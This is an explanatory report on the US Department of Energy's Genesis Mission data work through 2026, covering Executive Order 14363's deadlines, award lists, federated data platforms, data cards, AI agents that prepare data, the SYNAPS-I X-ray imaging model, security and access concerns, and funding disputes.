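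Respondents could submit up to five pages, down from 15 in 2024, and had until 14 January 2026. This time the Department of Energy (DOE) said in advance that it intended to post the non-confidential replies. The deadline fell five weeks after DOE announced its first awards, so the replies could influence later partnerships but not the initial choice of data projects.

On 24 November, eleven days after DOE issued the request, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Secretary of Energy to set up a computing platform for the mission, with secure access to "appropriate" datasets. These can be proprietary, federally curated or open, and DOE can add synthetic data generated on its computers.

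The main data clause gave the Secretary 120 days to identify initial data and model assets, "including digitization, standardization, metadata, and provenance tracking". The wording is unclear about whether DOE had to finish that work within 120 days or only identify what needed doing, but the second is more plausible given the state of the files. By the same deadline, the Secretary also had to produce a plan, with cybersecurity measures, for adding datasets from federally funded research, other agencies, universities and approved companies.

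The order sets its deadlines in days from signing, which correspond to these dates:

| Deadline | What the Secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify available computing, storage and networks |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Identify initial data and model assets, and plan how to add outside datasets |
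| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 (one year) | Send the President the first annual report |

The order schedules the challenges two months before the data, which suggests, as the ModCon call does, that DOE will choose data to suit a purpose. The order sets no target for the amount of data. The annual report has to cover shared access to data infrastructure, among other things, but DOE doesn't have to report how many datasets it has made AI-ready.

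For proprietary data, the Secretary must write standard data-use agreements and clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. Outside collaborators must go through vetting and follow uniform access rules, including those on classification, privacy and export control. None of these policies has its own deadline, although a company would presumably want to see them before contributing data. The order doesn't include FASST's promise of classified training datasets, and existing classification rules still govern access to such data. The order also provides no money.

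### The December 2025 awards

On 10 December, DOE announced more than $320 million in awards, funded by the July law and other appropriations. According to DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), the money would pay for ModCon, the American Science Cloud, 14 robotics and automation projects, and 37 "foundational AI" awards that combine data curation with model development. The announcement gives no total for data, and one is hard to work out because many projects do both.

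The Department of Energy selected Argonne to run ModCon for the full $30 million under Rick Stevens, who had drawn up the FASST token targets. In a separate list, the department assigns $40 million to the American Science Cloud, for a main project led by Oak Ridge and related work at Fermilab, Berkeley Lab and Jefferson Lab.

The clearest data projects are in a third list, the Department of Energy's *HR1 FY2025 AI investments*, which has 31 entries totaling $87 million. Judging by their titles and the laboratories' descriptions, about seven of these projects mainly prepare or combine data. Most of the others concern models, robots or digital twins (detailed simulations of particular machines). The share devoted to data is modest, given that the money came partly from a law whose first requirement was data curation, though ModCon and the American Science Cloud also do some of this work.

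Three of the seven came from a call in August 2025 that addressed several of the problems at GlueX. The DOE Office of Nuclear Physics' *Invited Applications* (2025) offered about $10 million in awards of $3 million to $5 million for AI-ready datasets, data standards and "documented expert knowledge". It prioritized data work over hardware and ruled out proposals from a single laboratory or about a single experiment, so GlueX could not have applied alone. This encourages applicants to develop standards that several experiments can share, but makes each project harder to coordinate.

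One of the three, led by Brookhaven, prepares data on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. The team plans quarterly releases that move from simulated to real data (Dunlop, 2026, *Treasure Connections*). Starting with simulations gives it known labels but leaves the messier measurements for later in a project of two or three years. Jefferson Lab leads the second, a data framework for particle accelerators. Berkeley Lab says the third, which it leads, labels low-energy nuclear physics data in real time and captures detailed metadata.

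The other four projects mostly combine data from several sources. LAMBDA will create a common data framework for DOE's structural biology and imaging facilities, and Knowledge Extraction will look for new physics in old and varied datasets, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science*. AI Universe will unify images and spectra from several cosmology experiments. TREASURE will convert collider data into tokens. In the project's proposal, Cavaliere, Hopkins and colleagues identify incompatible formats across detectors as the main barrier to AI-driven discovery in particle physics.

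## What the Genesis Mission has built for data in 2026, and what obstructs it

In November 2025 DOE asked the public to compare central data repositories with federated ones. By the spring of 2026 the Genesis Mission had chosen a federated design, in which each laboratory keeps its own data and gives others access through a shared platform. Dana Grisham of Sandia National Laboratories and Ana Kupresanin of Berkeley Lab lead the mission's data team, which covers both the science laboratories and the sites that maintain the country's nuclear weapons.

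### Data that stay at the laboratories

Grisham (2026) described the design at a DOE data conference in May. The owner of a collection registers it with the platform as a "data domain" but still curates the data, manages them over their lifetime and controls who can use them. A "data contract" sets out what the domain must do to take part. In commercial software, the owner usually promises a format, quality and update schedule in such a contract, so that a change at the source doesn't break other people's programs. Grisham doesn't give the terms of the Genesis contracts.

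Users reach all the domains through one gateway. Ordinary programs can query it through an API, and AI agents can use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Each dataset should carry a record of its provenance and licence, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team*. That would fix one of the gaps at GlueX if someone has the provenance information.

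The American Science Cloud (AmSC) has a similar structure. The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), an April presentation, describes AmSC as an environment to which laboratories contribute tools and services, "not centralized servers". Several of its parts are the laboratories' own data systems, including the Fermi Data Platform. Fermilab (2026) expects that researchers will eventually describe what they need in words, and AI tools will find the datasets, simulations and computers.

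FASST had promised a single large repository, but there are strong practical reasons against one. Copying the 610 petabytes at Brookhaven's data centre over a steady 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about a year and a half. The people who understand a dataset usually work where it was made, and owners of restricted data are more likely to join if they keep control of access.

But federation doesn't remove the need to copy data, because a developer who trains a large model still has to put the chosen files on fast storage near the supercomputer. A DOE talk published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) stresses that AI work needs quick access to "governed data rather than ad hoc copies". A private copy can easily lose its access rules and miss later corrections.

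A central archive like the Protein Data Bank is also better at enforcing quality, because its curators can send back a bad entry. Under federation, the laboratories that left the metadata incomplete are responsible for completing them. The data contracts therefore need to be strict enough that outsiders can interpret the files they find through the gateway, but not so strict that few owners join.

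### Metadata, data cards and datasheets

Grisham's minimum standard has three levels of documentation:

| Document | Contents | Who or what writes it | Which datasets get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue metadata | Standard fields that let software find and index the data | Software, where possible | Every dataset in the catalogue |
| Data card | Background, file structure, methods, and terms of access and reuse | Software or people | Every dataset, published or not |
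| Datasheet | How and why the data were made, intended uses, limitations, and experts' unwritten knowledge | People, perhaps from an AI draft | Published, "elite" datasets |

The data card is a short document, readable by both people and software, that is kept with the files. The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* calls for a card for every Genesis dataset, whatever its size or sensitivity, and says the owner should create it with the data or as soon as possible afterwards. This is probably the most useful of the three rules for new experiments, because people record what they did to the sample while they still remember it.

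The datasheet is the only level designed to capture what experts know but haven't written down, which at GlueX includes some of the missing information about measurement uncertainty. A data card can include methods, but software that drafts one can only use what it can find. The knowledge that is hardest to recover will therefore be recorded mainly in datasheets, which take the most human labour and which the fewest datasets will get. This is a defensible way to ration experts' time, but most datasets will have a card that describes the files and not how reliable the numbers are.

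### Agents that prepare data

ModCon is trying to automate most of the remaining work. Its main tool is the Data Science Agent Toolkit, developed by a team under Shreyas Cholia at Berkeley Lab. Scientists use it through an AI agent such as Claude or Codex. The toolkit gives the agent programs for preparing data, reference material to search, and written procedures for jobs such as drafting a data card. The goal is for the agent to turn raw data into training data on its own.

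People still have to find the data. ModCon employs "data detectives", researchers who identify and characterize data sources. Berkeley Lab contributes a team of them for biology, materials and applied energy.

ModCon's working definition of AI-ready is "getting to model.load(data) + additional metadata", meaning that a program can load the data into a model and some documentation comes with them. The definition is practical because a developer can check it in minutes, and it suits a consortium whose model teams all prepare data differently. It is also easy to meet, because data with wrong labels or a licence that forbids training will still load.

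ModCon's data standards team has been testing readiness-scoring tools on datasets already in the catalogue to decide which to use. The candidates include Cholia's toolkit and REDI, the Oak Ridge program that grades data on five levels. ModCon's April presentation summarizes the comparison in a table that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet compiled from the testers' report. A note under the table warns that missing information may have caused mismatched results, a caution that applies equally to AI-written data cards.

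The presentation gives no error rates for the scoring tools or the cards that agents draft. Even a low rate could matter, because a wrong unit or calibration date can spoil an analysis. If a card has 40 fields and an agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently, about a third of the cards would contain at least one error. ModCon could estimate the real rate with fairly little work by having instrument scientists check a random sample of cards.

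Grisham also wants the platform to store the agents' reasoning and results, and any corrections people make, and to use them to refine later models. The corrections could be valuable training data, but the archive would also contain uncorrected mistakes, which somebody will need to mark.

### Progress by the end of 2026

By April 2026, the mission's central catalogue gave access to eight data catalogues, and ModCon had released version 1 of the standards for all three levels of documentation. The eight catalogues contained "petabytes" of data, while the laboratories hold hundreds of petabytes. The data standards team's first task was to register data that were already open and curated, so these catalogues mostly show that existing catalogues can be connected. To curate new data, which was a separate task, ModCon had started a series of workshops and planned to certify datasets for Genesis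 use.

Work on models was ahead of work on data at that point. ModCon had collected more than 330 cards describing AI models and agents, and about 300 of them already fed a search tool that plans scientific workflows. Cards for datasets were to follow "soon". When ModCon asked some of its model teams for their top research needs, data extraction and cleaning ranked twelfth of thirteen, though ModCon expected the ranking to rise as the teams gained experience. The low ranking shows a weakness of letting model teams drive curation, because a team may not discover how bad its data are until it tries to train on them.

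DOE launched AmSC at a summit in July. The first round of funding gave 342 organizations, including universities and companies, access to it, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). By then the mission had spread well beyond DOE. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion across 278 projects. The total reached 297 projects on 8 October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). (DOE now uses "Super Intelligence" on its pages where it used to use "AI".) One of the October awards is explicitly for training data and will support a team led by the University of California San Diego in expanding the database of RNA structures fivefold.

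These figures count catalogues, organizations and projects. They do not include the number of datasets that became AI-ready during the year, which would matter most for the data goal.

It is also hard to tell whether DOE met the deadlines in the Genesis order. The order required the Secretary to seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform by 21 August. Early in the year, the mission's director, Darío Gil, said a minimum viable product would appear in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). The July launch came a month before the deadline and may well have met it, though GovCIO's account doesn't connect the two. FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* reports that DOE planned to deliver "on an ongoing basis", which suggests a series of releases instead of one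 formal demonstration. It is unclear whether DOE has delivered its first annual report to the President, due on 24 November.

### X-ray images and the SYNAPS-I model

SYNAPS-I, led by Alexander Hexemer at Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source, is a good example of what the platform can do for a facility. The team is building AI models for images from seven X-ray and neutron facilities. Hexemer says in Berkeley Lab's *How a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation* (2026) that existing models for recognizing everyday objects in photographs work poorly on scientific images. The team plans to train a billion-parameter foundation model on data from more than 100 beamlines, the stations where X-rays or neutrons reach a sample. The existing archive holds 50 billion images, according to ASNT's *Real-Time AI Transforming Large-Scale Imaging at National Labs*.

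The team started with segmentation and ptychography. Segmentation means marking every part of an image that belongs to a particular structure, such as a grain in a battery electrode. Scientists used to do much of this by hand, and a battery material can contain millions of grains. In ptychography, an X-ray beam scans a sample in overlapping spots, and a computer reconstructs a sharp image from the way the X-rays scatter.

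To study drought, researchers at the Advanced Light Source scanned grapevine stems with X-rays. The SYNAPS-I software reconstructed each stem in 3D and labelled the xylem vessels, the microscopic tubes that carry water. The results reached the beamline in about 15 minutes, according to Meta, while the experiment was still running. A scientist could then use them to decide what to scan next, which is impossible when the analysis takes weeks.

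The ptychography test imaged microelectronics and quantum samples at an Argonne beamline. SYNAPS-I processed 1.3 terabytes of data on a single graphics processor (GPU) as the data arrived. ASNT estimates that a comparable experiment without AI would take about 2,500 GPU hours. ASNT also reports images with ten times better resolution and contrast, produced 100 times faster than in similar experiments.

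The speedup is so large that the exact factor hardly matters, but the gain in quality is harder to judge. A neural network can produce sharp detail that isn't in the sample, and ASNT doesn't report a comparison with a sample of known structure. The developers reduced this risk by building the physics of the imaging into the model. They also sent the saved data to Argonne's supercomputing centre for further refinement, so the instant image is probably best treated as a preview.

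Neither Berkeley Lab nor ASNT explains how the team labels its training images or what it records about each sample. Images are easier to pool than most facility data, such as photoemission spectra, because a reconstructed volume looks much the same whichever beamline produced it.

AmSC's contribution so far is useful but mundane. Lee, writing for the Advanced Light Source, interviewed Dylan McReynolds, who leads its work on data platforms. The SYNAPS-I facilities used to rely on an outside company to transfer files, but the platform now has its own service. The team also uses the platform's job scheduler to start reconstructions. McReynolds acknowledges that the team could do all of this before, but says common tools are easier to maintain and share. The next step is a service that keeps trained models loaded on DOE's supercomputers, so nobody has to reload them for each new dataset. McReynolds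 expects the platform to improve data processing for hundreds of experiments a year at the project's 17 tomography beamlines, which make three-dimensional scans like those of the grapevines.

### Agreements, security and old records

In May, Grisham gave a partial list of the problems that the data team still had to solve. The first was data use agreements, both with outside partners and among DOE sites. By April, DOE had already approved standard agreements for open and non-open projects, an addendum for proprietary data and a one-page confidentiality agreement for first conversations with companies. All 17 laboratories had accepted a common framework for working together, and under a master document, local DOE offices no longer had to approve each domestic agreement. However, the model teams still had to turn their draft plans with companies into signed agreements.

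Security is probably the harder problem. The platform has green, yellow and red security zones, which presumably run from open to highly restricted. Grisham says federation will only work if a workflow can cross such boundaries. The sites therefore need compatible rules, because an analysis that needs data from two laboratories can't be completed if only one of them accepts the user's credentials.

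AI agents make access to data harder to control. Existing access rules are mostly designed for people who log in and open a few files. An agent working for a user might search thousands of datasets in an hour, so DOE has to decide whether to give the agent all of that user's permissions or only some.

Agents also increase what security officials call the mosaic effect, in which harmless datasets reveal a secret when combined. For example, a building's electricity use, delivery records and staff schedules might each be innocuous but together show when a classified test took place. The rule that the Johns Hopkins group proposed in 2024 for pathogen data cannot catch this, because it judges one dataset at a time. A good catalogue makes the problem worse, because it would help spies as well as scientists find related datasets.

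Old archives raise the same concern. One of the mission's challenges is to digitize eight decades of nuclear research and put it in a secure, searchable database, which the Department of Energy (DOE) says will inform energy and security decisions. DOE's $293 million call for proposals in 2026 didn't include this challenge. It probably falls to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons programme and is handling the security-focused challenges separately. Someone will have to scan the records and also consider what they reveal once a machine can search them all together.

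Grisham also lists the data skills of DOE's staff. Standards and agents won't help much at a beamline if nobody there knows what a good data card should contain.

### Arguments about focus and money

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that DOE is attempting too much. Before the July awards, it urged the department to choose between the shared platform and the science challenges, and to pursue fewer than the 26 challenges it had announced. If DOE chose the platform, the Institute advised it to be selective about the components, because companies already lead in scientific AI models, are moving into robotic laboratories, and spend far more on computing than the government can. The Institute made an exception for datasets, which it considers a clear DOE strength because no company has comparable accelerators and light sources.

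This is a good argument for giving data a larger share of the money, but a weaker one against the platform. The catalogue, gateway and access rules would let people use the data, and companies have little reason to build them. The Institute itself wants systems that give different partners access to different parts of a dataset. It also concedes that cutting the list of challenges would cause friction, because some laboratories and their representatives in Congress would lose out. DOE instead expanded the list to 33 in July as other agencies joined.

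A more serious complaint is that Genesis takes money from other research. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that critics find the administration's research goals hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies. On the day of the $5 billion announcement, the White House's senior science adviser said that overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) reports that Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

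The Institute for Progress says most of the mission's early funding came from DOE's regular appropriations, including money for work the Office of Science already supported, or from the laboratories' discretionary research funds. The critics are right if laboratories dropped other research to pay for the mission's projects, but not if existing projects continued under a new name. To settle the dispute, outsiders would need a list of what each award replaced.

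Gil told FedScoop that the mission is "limited by funding" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both chambers of Congress have rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion DOE office for AI and quantum computing. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in 2027, and the laboratories are running on a stopgap budget that expires on 11 December. Gil also wants Congress to write the mission into law, which matters for data in particular because a catalogue needs upkeep for decades and FASST lapsed within months of a change of administration.

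Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets AI-ready still requires "a huge amount of effort". Companies have pledged $2.5 billion to the mission, largely as computing, tokens and access to models. These will help run the agents that draft data cards, but DOE's own budget will have to cover most of the salaries of the people who check the cards and write the datasheets.
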